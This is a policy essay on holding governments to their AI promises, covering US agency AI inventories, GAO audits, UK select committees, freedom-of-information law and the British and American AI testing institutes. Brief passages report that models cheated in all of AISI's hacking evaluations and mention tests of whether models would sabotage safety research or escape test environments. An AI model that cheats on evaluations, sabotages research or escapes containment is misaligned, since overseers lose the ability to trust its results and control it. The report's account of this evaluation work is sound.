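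Computing power raises a similar problem. In January 2025 the UK government promised to expand the country's public computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030. A government summary of the results gives a rise from 2 to 21 exaflops (a measure of computing speed) between 2024 and 2025, and a target of 420. That target is twenty times the 2025 figure, and measured from that figure, the expansion had not started. Yet the progress report cites the supercomputer that Britain switched on in July 2025 as evidence that the government was already keeping the promise. Ministers could have avoided the confusion by publishing the starting figure with the target.

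Industry also had reservations, although it liked the plan. *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, points out that many of the actions closest to real-world impact were still in progress, including spreading successful trials across the country and helping small firms. Most of the completed work it praises is plans, designated sites and new institutions, but techUK expects people to judge the plan increasingly by whether organisations use AI.

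Very little of the progress report concerns safety. One of its seven subject areas covers regulation, safety and assurance, and a good part of that area is about helping regulators get AI products to market sooner. The main safety items are £240 million for the AI Security Institute, which had tested 30 frontier models, and an £11 million fund for companies that check AI systems, which had yet to open for applications. The headline statistics cover investment, computing power, training courses and chest X-rays, but not safety. Even a score of 50 out of 50 would not advance Labour's promise of binding regulation.

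### Designing a duty that works

The American and British cases suggest some fairly cheap improvements. First, governments could publish a list of the bodies that have to report. Lawrence and colleagues had to build their own list of 220 from a government handbook, and could not be sure whether an agency inside a larger department had to file a separate inventory. With an official list, anyone could find out in a few minutes which bodies had failed to file.

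The deadline and any change to it also need to be public. If OMB has a good reason to postpone, such as a shutdown, it loses nothing by announcing the new date before the old one passes.

Every body on the list should then file something, even if it has nothing to report. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) is a good model. The commission, a small agency, declared on 15 January 2026 that it had found no uses to report beyond common commercial software. In one short table, it listed the products it used for each everyday task, such as Microsoft's Copilot for drafting documents, with a rough number of users. Readers can therefore tell that the commission did not simply forget to file.

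Old filings should stay online in a form that software can compare. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) offers its 2024 and 2025 lists for download. Because the earlier version was still available, Friedler could see that the Department of Veterans Affairs had given more detail in 2024 about how it protected veterans from faulty AI. Each entry also needs a permanent number, since agencies rename their projects. OMB requires such numbers but lets agencies delete them from the public version, which makes the archive much less useful to outsiders than to OMB.

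The hardest part of a reporting duty is imposing consequences when an agency fails to meet it. The Small Business Administration posted its first AI inventory in March 2026, two months after that year's deadline and four years after the first inventories were due. In May GAO criticised the agency's reporting, and later that month a House committee advanced a bill to make it report on its AI every year, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general's findings followed in September, and the agency accepted all six recommendations. The pressure had some effect, but it took three bodies to apply it to one small agency.

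A fine would do little, because one part of the government would be paying another. OMB could instead publish a table the day after each deadline, marking each agency as filed, nothing to report or missing. Some evidence suggests that exposure helps. After Stanford's researchers released their findings in December 2022, eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. Nearly all the late filers the researchers knew of were large agencies whose finances OMB has extra authority over, so pressure from OMB may have mattered more than the bad publicity. A table from OMB would apply both kinds of pressure. If an agency is marked missing year after year, Congress could make part of its technology budget conditional on filing.

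Officials reasonably complain that reports take time from people who have little of it. Of the chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named by October 2024, 89% also held another post, and 65% of agencies had not asked Congress for money specifically for AI. FedScoop's *Stanford report*, an article on the same research, quotes the researchers' warning that tight deadlines and a focus on compliance could create "a culture of compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules on paper and neglect their purpose. Only nine of 42 compliance plans explained how safeguards worked, which suggests that this was already happening.

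The complaint is a good argument for asking fewer questions about harmless uses. OMB already lets agencies declare 20 common ones, such as transcribing meetings and sorting email, on a single form. Its nine questions about risk, which cover matters such as testing, independent review and appeals, apply only to high-impact uses in full operation. Only about 430 entries across the whole government, or 12% of the inventory, are high-impact, and that includes uses still in preparation, so staff shortages are a weak excuse for answering badly.

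Lighter rules for low-risk AI give agencies another reason to classify their systems as low-risk. OMB could counter this by requiring agencies to publish a short explanation, perhaps a paragraph, whenever they decide that a use they had presumed to be high-impact is not. The 2025 inventory would have required 110 of these explanations.

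## Auditors, legislatures and information law

Several public bodies and laws provide ways to get answers that an agency does not have to give an outside researcher. Public auditors can ask for an agency's records and interview its staff, and parliamentary committees can question ministers and expect a written reply. Britain's climate law requires the government to answer an independent monitor every year. Freedom-of-information law lets anyone request documents and challenge a refusal. Evidence gathered by outside researchers can also support each of these processes.

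### One American audit, from 2023 to 2026

In December 2023 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, published a review of how 23 large civilian agencies were following the government's rules on AI. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, can start a review without a request from Congress, and did so here.

The auditors started by listing requirements, much as the makers of trackers do, drawing them from one law and three guidance documents. They compared each agency's inventory of AI uses with the official template, checked electronically for missing data and duplicates, and questioned officials. GAO then showed agencies a draft and printed their comments in the final report. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five of them had supplied complete information on every use.

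GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, according to a later GAO review, three agencies had implemented four of them.

| What GAO asked for | Recommendations | Implemented by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the inventory of AI uses | 15 | 0 |
| Plan how to bring AI uses into line with a 2020 executive order, or retire them | 10 | 0 |
| Review the agency's legal powers over AI and send a plan to OMB | 4 | 1 |
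| Carry out government-wide tasks, such as guidance and workforce planning | 6 | 3 |

Three of the 19 agencies had done something, but none had finished its list of recommendations. Agencies had told GAO that they expected to complete 15 of the open recommendations by about the end of January 2025, but six months later GAO had not counted any of them as implemented. Some of the work may have been finished by then, because GAO closes a recommendation only once it has seen proof. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, told GAO that it had updated its inventory but didn't send a copy.

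The most awkward of the four successes concerns OMB, which GAO had asked to publish a timetable for its AI guidance. OMB objected that Biden's executive order 14110 already contained one, and in July 2024 GAO agreed and closed the recommendation as implemented. Trump revoked the order six months later, but GAO still included the recommendation in its July 2025 total. An "implemented" status shows only that a recommendation had been met when the auditor checked, so researchers who rely on it should find out whether the measure is still in place.

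Four out of 35 is a poor result after 19 months, though GAO usually measures implementation after five years. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the director of OMB, reports that agencies across the government had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, while OMB had implemented 50%. The AI recommendations will be five years old in December 2028, and by then some will no longer be relevant. One went to USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration has dismantled.

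The same letter shows that a list of open recommendations can shrink without the agency implementing them. In August 2024, OMB had 37 open recommendations that GAO considered a priority. By the summer of 2026, 24 had left the list, but OMB had implemented only 11 of them. GAO had closed eight as no longer valid and removed the priority label from the other five.

The White House rejected outright only one of the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) AI recommendations, which concerned the plans for regulating AI that agencies owed in 2021. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was supposed to determine which agencies had to produce a plan, and GAO asked it to tell them. OSTP replied that it had to decide which agencies were covered but had no duty to inform them, according to FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI*.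 That may be a correct reading of the rules, but it defeats their purpose, and some agencies told GAO they hadn't known they were covered. In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* for OSTP highlighted national science goals and research security, but no longer AI. OSTP had implemented three of its six priority recommendations in the previous year. The AI recommendation may have been among them, or GAO may have stopped pressing for it.

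Stanford's researchers lacked the same list in 2022 and could only estimate how many agencies were covered. GAO could ask the agencies, and learned that some were failing to comply because nobody had told them to. Much of an audit's value comes from explanations like this, which outsiders can rarely get from published documents.

### What auditors take from outsiders

Auditors also use information from outsiders. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases of AI by four agencies. The auditors searched the public inventories and news reports to find the civilian purchases, so a journalist's story about a government contract could lead to an audit of it. For the military purchases, they worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They found that none of the four agencies was systematically recording what it learned from buying AI, and all four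 agreed to start.

Experts can contribute more directly. In March 2026 GAO published a review of privacy and AI that relied on a panel of specialists to identify the main difficulties agencies face. The auditors compared ten of these difficulties with OMB's guidance and found that it fully addressed two. OMB sent no comments on the draft.

GAO's September 2025 review is useful to anyone who wants to build a tracker. It lists 94 current AI requirements that apply across the US government, with the body responsible for each and how often it must act. Several entries include dates, such as the requirement that agencies publish an AI strategy by 30 September 2025. The auditors didn't assess whether agencies had complied, so a tracker would have to add that information.

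An audit can miss things too. The Small Business Administration was one of three agencies that reported no uses of AI in GAO's 2023 review. GAO later found that it had been using at least one system it should have listed, though the system may have come into use after that review. Hansen reports in *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* that officials blamed staff turnover and a lack of documentation, and that an internal inventory from 2024 had never left the agency. An agency's claim to have no AI is hard to disprove from the outside, and the 2023 review concentrated on the agencies that had reported some.

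### When agencies refuse

OMB and OSTP declined to meet GAO's staff for the 2025 review, although OSTP sent written comments. OMB writes the rules on how agencies use AI, so the auditors had to describe those rules without interviewing the people who wrote them.

The refusals were part of a wider pattern. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* describes a May 2026 staff meeting where GAO's leaders spoke of "significant access issues" and named five bodies as particularly uncooperative, including OMB and the Commerce Department. CAISI, the American testing institute, is part of Commerce, so an audit of how the government tests frontier models would depend on that department's cooperation. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, September 2026) covers a review of how far Trump's cost-cutting team had got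 into six agencies' computer systems. GAO couldn't establish the full extent of the access, and two agencies disputed its authority to investigate.

Some agencies argue that GAO has no authority when a committee's senior Democrat, rather than its Republican chair, requests a review. Even if they are right, that doesn't excuse the White House offices in this case, because GAO carried out both of its general AI reviews on the comptroller general's own authority.

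GAO's general counsel told NOTUS that the office still gets what it needs for most of its work. Resistance did not begin with Trump, as Biden's Education Department also regularly delayed handing over information. How much worse the problem has become is hard to judge because GAO does not count how many of its reviews meet with refusals. It could easily start, and the figure would be worth publishing every year.

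When a consumer protection agency refused to cooperate in 2025, GAO's analysts relied on court filings, official notices and press releases. Outside researchers use the same material, and a well-kept tracker would have saved the analysts some time. But an audit based only on public records loses most of its advantage over a tracker.

GAO can sue for records, although it rarely does. In 2002 a judge dismissed its best-known attempt, a suit against Vice-President Dick Cheney, ruling that the comptroller general had no standing to sue. Congress strengthened its power to sue in 2017. In practice GAO depends on Congress, which can hold hearings, withhold money or write a recommendation into law.

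In two recent cases, Congress has been asked to use the last of these. The *Small Business Administration Artificial Intelligence Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, a House bill, would order the agency to carry out GAO's recommendations and to produce a plan for doing so within 45 days. In October 2026, GAO suggested that Congress consider giving the Pentagon a similar order.

The Pentagon case is the closest GAO has come to auditing a promise about AI safety. In 2022 the department adopted a plan for "Responsible AI", its term for making military AI safe and trustworthy, with 64 lines of work. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised oversight posts by February 2026. The department had also moved the chief AI officer down a level in August 2025, from reporting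 to the deputy secretary of defence to reporting to an under secretary. A tracker of published documents would have shown a strategy, a set of principles and a responsible office, but it took an audit to reveal the unfilled posts.

### Auditors in Britain and the EU

Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) examines whether government departments get value for the money they spend. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reviewed the 2021 national AI strategy, which had promised to make the public sector an example of safe and ethical use. The NAO found no coherent plan for keeping that promise. Responsibility was spread over many bodies, with no overall arrangement for governing their work. Ministers were drafting a new strategy, but the NAO's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI* notes that the draft did not settle who was responsible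 for it, how to fund it or how to measure its progress.

A university co-wrote the National Audit Office (NAO) report, according to *UK government's approach to realizing benefits of AI assessed in new report* (Parton, 2024). For an academic who wants to influence how government uses AI, co-writing an NAO report is probably more effective than publishing separately, because the report goes to a committee of MPs that can question the officials named in it.

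The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, published a special report on AI in May 2024 that dealt mainly with investment. The report found that the Commission had done too little to coordinate its plans with those of member states and lacked a proper system for monitoring what EU-funded AI projects achieved. The court published the Commission's replies alongside the report, as it does for all its special reports.

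Most of this work concerns adoption, spending and paperwork, and little concerns the dangers of frontier models. Auditors are most comfortable when they have a budget or a written rule to check against, and until recently AI safety had few of either. That is a weaker reason for avoiding the subject now, at least in Britain, where the AI Security Institute has a large budget. The National Audit Office's *The NAO’s AI Strategy* promises independent assurance over how public bodies use AI. An obvious addition would be an audit of whether the institute's tests change what companies or ministers do, and NAO staff could see test results that the institute has to keep from the public.

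### How a select committee gets an answer

A select committee is a group of MPs from several parties that scrutinises a department or a subject. It opens an inquiry by publishing its questions and inviting anyone to send written evidence. Members then choose witnesses, question them in public and agree a report with numbered recommendations. By convention the government should reply in writing within two months, but no law requires it to, and a minister can send a long reply that doesn't address the recommendations.

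The Public Accounts Committee follows up the NAO's work and normally questions senior civil servants rather than ministers. Its inquiry into AI is a good one to trace because the record is unusually complete. Its *Use of AI in Government* (2024) lists an opening date of 31 October 2024, a report on 26 March 2025, government replies that July and September, and a follow-up letter from the responsible department in November.

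The committee made 13 recommendations, and HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the official reply, agreed with all of them. In some cases agreement committed the government to little, since two of the recommendations asked the Cabinet Office only to "consider" something. But the reply also gave a target date for each recommendation, so the committee could check whether the government had done what it agreed to do.

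In May 2026 the department's top official wrote again. Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), says the department had completed one recommendation, on digital skills, and had moved the dates of five others because of limited resources and a reorganisation.

| Recommendation | Original date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the cost of outdated computer systems | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
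| Track the money for replacing them | January 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Publish a framework for buying AI | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Consider requiring progress on AI in annual reports | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Consider placing senior digital staff in every department | June 2026 | December 2026 |

Three of the five dates had passed four months before the letter revised them. Even so, this delay was handled better than that of the promised AI bill, which never had a date. An official had to give reasons and a new date in writing, and the committee published the letter. All the new dates fall in 2026, so the committee can ask about them all in January.

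Researchers can follow the process without attending a hearing. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report*, now in its 22nd edition, gives the government's account of every outstanding committee recommendation, including some from the parliament elected in 2017. The National Audit Office's *Cross-government* page links to its public tracker of NAO recommendations since April 2019. However, searching only for AI in titles can miss relevant material. Beyond the Vote lists the May letter as being about "Government Cyber Resilience", whereas the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) has "Use of AI in Government" in its title.

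One of the committee's recommendations concerned the register of algorithms, which departments had been slow to fill. The government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool that the rule covered and departments had identified by March of that year. This commitment can be checked, but departments that had looked less carefully for their tools had fewer records to publish. The commitment also left out arm's-length bodies, the agencies that work at some distance from ministers.

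### How often governments accept what committees recommend

The best-known British evidence comes from Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London, who studied seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010. Governments accepted about 40% of the committees' recommendations and implemented a similar share. They were more willing to accept small changes, but about a third of the recommendations for significant policy changes also succeeded.

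These figures can overstate or understate a committee's influence. A committee may recommend something the department had already decided to do, in which case acceptance shows no influence. Ministers also sometimes reject a proposal and adopt it a few years later under another name. Russell and Benton also thought committees had effects that no count of recommendations could capture. Officials told them that they prepared decisions more carefully because they might have to defend them at a hearing.

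An AI bill would be a significant change, so a committee that calls for one probably faces worse odds than average. Business Quarter noted that a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill in September 2026. A formal reply was due in November under the two-month convention, and on 30 November Burnham in effect answered by putting international principles first. The next test is the government's reply to *Guardrails for growth*, which Liam Byrne's committee published on 18 November 2026 and which lists ten gaps in British law. That reply is due around 18 January 2027.

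A coder can prepare for that reply by making a table with one row for each gap and four possible answers: accepted with a date, accepted without a date, rejected, and not answered. Governments often discuss a recommendation for several paragraphs without stating whether ministers accept it, and those recommendations count as not answered. The table would be useful to the committee's staff, who seldom have time to follow up old reports once a new inquiry has begun.

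Between inquiries, any MP or peer can put a written question to a department, and the wording makes a large difference. In February 2026 a member asked what assessment the government had made of the adequacy of risk modelling for frontier AI. Kanishka Narayan's answer, in the UK Parliament record, opens with the reasons for setting up the AI Security Institute. The following month, the government was asked what mechanisms exist for the institute to receive systematic information about AI incidents in critical national infrastructure, also in the UK Parliament record. This question was harder to answer with background because it was about whether something specific exists. Byrne's committee later found that developers have no duty to report incidents. Researchers who know which facts are missing can draft questions like the second and offer them to a member.

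### Could the climate model work for AI?

Britain's Climate Change Committee has to return to the same subject every year, whereas other committees choose their subjects and move on. The Climate Change Act 2008 created this independent group of experts and set a legal target for emissions, which since 2019 has been net zero by 2050. Parliament also approves five-year limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, about 12 years in advance. The committee must report to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year, and the government must publish a response by 15 October.

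The evidence on the influence of the UK's Climate Change Committee is encouraging but mixed. Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan found that politicians from different parties relied on its analysis as a trusted source in parliamentary debates. Campaigners have also used the targets to challenge the government in court. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net zero strategy was unlawful because ministers had not properly shown how their policies would meet the legal limit on emissions, and in 2024 it ruled against the replacement plan too.

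Yet the committee can't make a government act. In 2024, 16 years after the Act passed, it judged that credible plans covered only about a third of the emission cuts needed for Britain's 2030 target. British emissions have roughly halved since 1990, but much of that came from the decline of coal, and it's hard to tell how much would have happened without the committee. Parliament can also repeal the Act, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to do so.

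Copying this for AI is difficult because AI safety has no unit in which to set a target. Climate targets can be set in tonnes of carbon dioxide because a tonne is the same wherever it comes from, and scientists can estimate what a given total will do to the climate. The numbers in AI policy mostly measure something other than safety. Britain's goal of expanding public computing power twentyfold is measurable, but meeting it would not make anyone safer. The EU's computing threshold determines which models a rule covers but does not limit the risk they may pose.

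Parliament could instead set targets for what the government and developers do. It might require the AI Security Institute to test every frontier model before its release in Britain, or developers to report serious incidents within a fixed number of hours. Anyone with access to the records could check whether they had complied. However, these are targets for outputs, and no AI target now available limits the cause of harm itself, as the carbon budgets do by limiting emissions.

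Carbon budgets work partly because they are set more than a decade ahead, which gives power companies time to plan. But AI changes so fast that a target set 12 years ahead would be meaningless, and even an annual report would sometimes be out of date when it appeared. An AI monitor would need the power to publish whenever it saw reason to, and Parliament would need to review the targets every year or so.

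The duty to respond seems the part of the climate model most worth copying, because none of these objections applies to it. Without first agreeing on how to measure risk, Parliament could require an independent body to report each year on what ministers had promised about AI and what they had done, and could require ministers to respond by a fixed date. A government that had dropped a promise would then have to admit it or publish a response each year that avoided the subject.

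### Freedom of information

Freedom-of-information law is the only one of these tools that anyone can use without persuading an auditor or a politician. In the US, a person writes to an agency and describes the records they want. The agency has 20 working days to decide, although many take far longer. It may withhold material under nine exemptions. Those most likely to matter for AI safety cover classified information, companies' trade secrets and confidential business information, and the internal discussions that precede a decision. A requester who is refused can appeal to the agency and then sue.

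The first dispute can be over whether information law covers a body at all. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, to advise it and the president. The commission met largely in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, requested the commission's records and sued in September 2019 after it didn't get them. The government's lawyers argued that the commission was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act.

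That December, Judge Trevor McFadden disagreed, because Congress had described the commission as an independent establishment in the executive branch, and the Act's definition of an agency includes such establishments. In June 2020 he ruled that the commission was also subject to the law that requires federal advisory committees to meet in public and open their papers. He rejected the government's argument that a body couldn't be both an agency and an advisory committee.

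The second ruling was arguably more useful. Under freedom-of-information law, a researcher has to know what to ask for and then wait, whereas the law on advisory committees requires the body to open its meetings and papers without a request. EPIC also won early enough to make a difference, before the commission delivered its final report in March 2021. The documents it obtained included a 2019 presentation that compared American and Chinese technology and described state surveillance as an important early customer for AI in China. Outsiders could therefore see some of what the commissioners had been shown before they made their recommendations to the president.

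The first step in finding out whether information law covers a new AI body is to read the text that created it. CAISI is part of a federal department, so the Freedom of Information Act covers it. The company board committees that are to receive safety reports under the White House Accord are private, so citizens can't use the Act to request the reports from them. The Act would cover copies that reached a government agency, but its exemption for confidential business information might well protect them.

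Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 also gives public bodies 20 working days to respond to requests. Requesters can complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used the Act to obtain the conversations that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had held with ChatGPT in his official role. Parliament can exempt a body from the Act, as it did in 2022 with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, including work on AI safety.

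The AI Security Institute has been part of a government department since it began, so the Act applies, but a request for its test results would face several exemptions. Companies give it access to models in confidence and would object that disclosure would harm their commercial interests. Officials could also cite national security. Narayan told Parliament that the institute works with the national security community. Information from the intelligence agencies is exempt however strong the public interest in it. Most of the other exemptions require officials to weigh the public interest, so a requester could argue that it favours disclosure.

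Asking for facts about the institute's work makes more sense than asking for its test results. A researcher might ask how many frontier models it tested before release in a given year, how many times a company refused or delayed access, and how many incident reports it received. Such totals reveal no method of attack and need not identify a company. The request should also be narrow because a central government department can refuse one that would take more than about 24 hours of staff time to answer.

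An information request can be useful even when it doesn't produce the information. If officials reply that they don't hold a figure for how often companies denied access, that shows the government isn't tracking it, and an MP can ask the minister why. If officials have the figure but withhold it, they have to name the exemption they are using, which the requester can challenge.

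## Government testing institutes and the publication of their results

By January 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested 30 frontier models. By May its American counterpart, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, Tom's Hardware reported. Outsiders can read the results of only a small part of this work. Six steps separate a government's promise to test advanced models from a decision based on the results, and most of them are at least partly hidden.

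| Step | What outsiders can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A developer gives access to a model | Announcements of agreements | The terms, the date access began, any refusals |
| The institute chooses its tests | Public benchmarks and software tools | Private and classified tests |
| It runs them | The set-up, if a report describes it | Full logs, and tests that never led to a report |
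| It tells the developer what it found | Company blog posts about fixes | Findings the company did not act on |
| Officials decide what to publish | The published report | Who decided, and what they left out |
| Policymakers use the results | Speeches, letters, purchasing rules | Private briefings |

The details of a test's set-up can change its result. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications, includes a finding that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a low score may reflect a limit on computing power. Another post reports that models cheated in all of the institute's evaluations of hacking ability, which means a high score may reflect cheating.

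Outsiders know least about the last step, whether government agencies use the test results. The Wilson Center's audit found no public record of US agencies using CAISI's findings, and it suggested that confusion in the industry about what benchmarks mean could be the reason. That might explain why agencies ignore the findings, but not why the public can't tell whether they use them. At least one formal channel exists. NIST, the standards body that houses CAISI, lists an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations when the government buys models for USAi, its service for federal staff. If the purchasing agency named the evaluation behind each approval, outsiders could start to trace how the results are used.

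### The promise of access before release

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). At Bletchley that November, governments and companies agreed to testing before release, but the published summary named no models and set no minimum period of access.

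In February 2024 the AI Security Institute reported that it had begun testing models before release. Two months later Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given it early access, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Both reports can be true, because the institute needed to test only one model to have begun. Firmer public evidence of pre-release testing came in November and December 2024, when the British and American institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

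Access in both countries is still voluntary. The AI Security Institute says it regularly tests leading systems before release, and it has announced partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In the US, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI early access, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Meta is not among the five companies with US agreements, although Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American developer now took part.

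The same month, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the three new agreements. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The agreements may well still be in force, but outsiders lost the official page they would have cited.

A coder should mark the 2023 promise as partly kept. The institutes have published evidence of early access to at least three models, the two from 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5. Neither institute publishes how many frontier models came out without a government test, or how many days its testers had with each model. A yearly list of new frontier models, showing which ones the institute had tested before release, would provide most of this missing information without revealing any test results.

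### What the two institutes have published

Few of AISI's posts are about named models. Its list has 74 posts from January 2025 to 26 October 2026, and seven of them name a commercial model in the title or summary that the institute had tested. These seven posts cover ten models, of which Anthropic made five, OpenAI two and Chinese developers three. None came from Google, Meta or xAI. The count understates the institute's coverage, since one post from early 2026 describes tests of seven models without naming them in the summary.

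The AI Security Institute has also published combined results. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's first public overview, which drew on two years of testing. Legislators can use such a report to learn how fast models are improving at biology or hacking, but it is less useful for finding out whether a particular company's safeguards worked.

CAISI's reports on named models in the same period have been about Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, followed by reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. When CAISI and AISI found security problems in OpenAI and Anthropic systems, CAISI referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the improvements that followed, so the companies decided how much the public learned about the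 flaws.

One reason for the imbalance is probably that most of these Chinese models are open-weight. Anyone can download them, so CAISI needs no company's permission to test them and has no relationship to protect. The Trump administration also asked for this work in its AI Action Plan, which called for evaluating whether Chinese models follow Communist Party positions. CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking a "CCP alignment score" alongside its results on hacking, programming, science and mathematics.

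The reports are fairly detailed. CAISI published 21 pages on GLM-5.2, with appendices on the benchmarks, test set-up and statistics, and disclosed that it had also used results reported by the developer. Because both institutes publish, outsiders can compare their findings. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. AISI found that the same model and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The estimates are compatible because CAISI combined several kinds of ability, while AISI measured only hacking. A minister who quoted CAISI's figure in a debate on cyber security would therefore overstate the frontier's lead.

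The institutes can publish quickly when they choose to.

| Model | Publisher | Tested before release? | Days from release to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Both | Yes | 28 |
| o1 (2024) | Both | Yes | 13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (2025) | CAISI | No | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | AISI | Yes | 2 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Both | No | 7 |

All five reports came out after the public could already use the model, so no outsider could have used them to argue against a release. The report on Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because the institutes published it four days before the date by which the developer, Moonshot AI, planned to make the model available for download, a step that can't be reversed.

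In June 2026 it was unclear whether the American centre, CAISI, would keep publishing reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out executive order 14409. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the centre resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

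The Kimi K3 report followed on 23 July. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, said CAISI had stopped publishing its research. But NIST's website lists newer items from CAISI, including one on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, so publication is better described as "interrupted" than "stopped". Outsiders can't tell how many finished reports the government held back, because CAISI doesn't publish a list of its completed evaluations.

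### How much of the Kimi K3 report can be checked

The joint assessment, which CAISI (2026) published with AISI, covers only hacking, and the institutes call it preliminary. They used two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards taking control of the target. The other, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

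| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to the most serious level | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The report's evidence supports its main finding, that Kimi K3 was well behind the American models. The gap on ExploitBench is too large to be chance. The count of completed attacks is weaker evidence, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

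CAISI also rates models on a single scale of hacking ability, using a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, so if the lower-scoring model solves half of a set of tasks, the higher-scoring one should solve about 91%. CAISI states in the report that Kimi K3's score is more uncertain than the others' because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

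An outside team could repeat part of the work. ExploitBench is public, and once Moonshot releases the model, anyone with enough computing power can run the benchmark on it. The network attack is harder to repeat because AISI built the simulation itself. The American models' scores are harder still to reproduce, because the institutes tested those models with safeguards switched off and the public can't get those versions.

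AISI summarised the report as showing that Kimi K3 trails the leading American models, but two other findings seem more important for safety. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network once without help, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. The institutes thought it could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

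### Who controls the institutes

The British and American governments each created their institute without passing a law. British ministers announced theirs in a policy paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and the US Commerce Department set up the American one under President Biden. A government that creates a body this way can also rename it, change its purpose or replace its director without asking the legislature.

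Both governments have used this freedom. When ministers renamed the British institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on crime and national security and would not work on bias or free speech. The American institute became CAISI that June, and by November 2026 the Commerce Department had renamed it again, as CAISSI. Its mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial systems.

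Neither name now contains the word "safety", but a name is weak evidence of what an institute does. Since it was renamed, AISI has still worked on safety questions, publishing tests of whether models would sabotage safety research or escape the closed environments used to test them.

Money and staff are better evidence. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer reports a slightly smaller gap, with the British institute having almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The two outlets may be counting different years, but on either figure the United States, where most frontier developers are based, spends far less than Britain on testing them.

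The American centre has also had unstable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre would be of little use to outsiders if it needed White House approval to publish.

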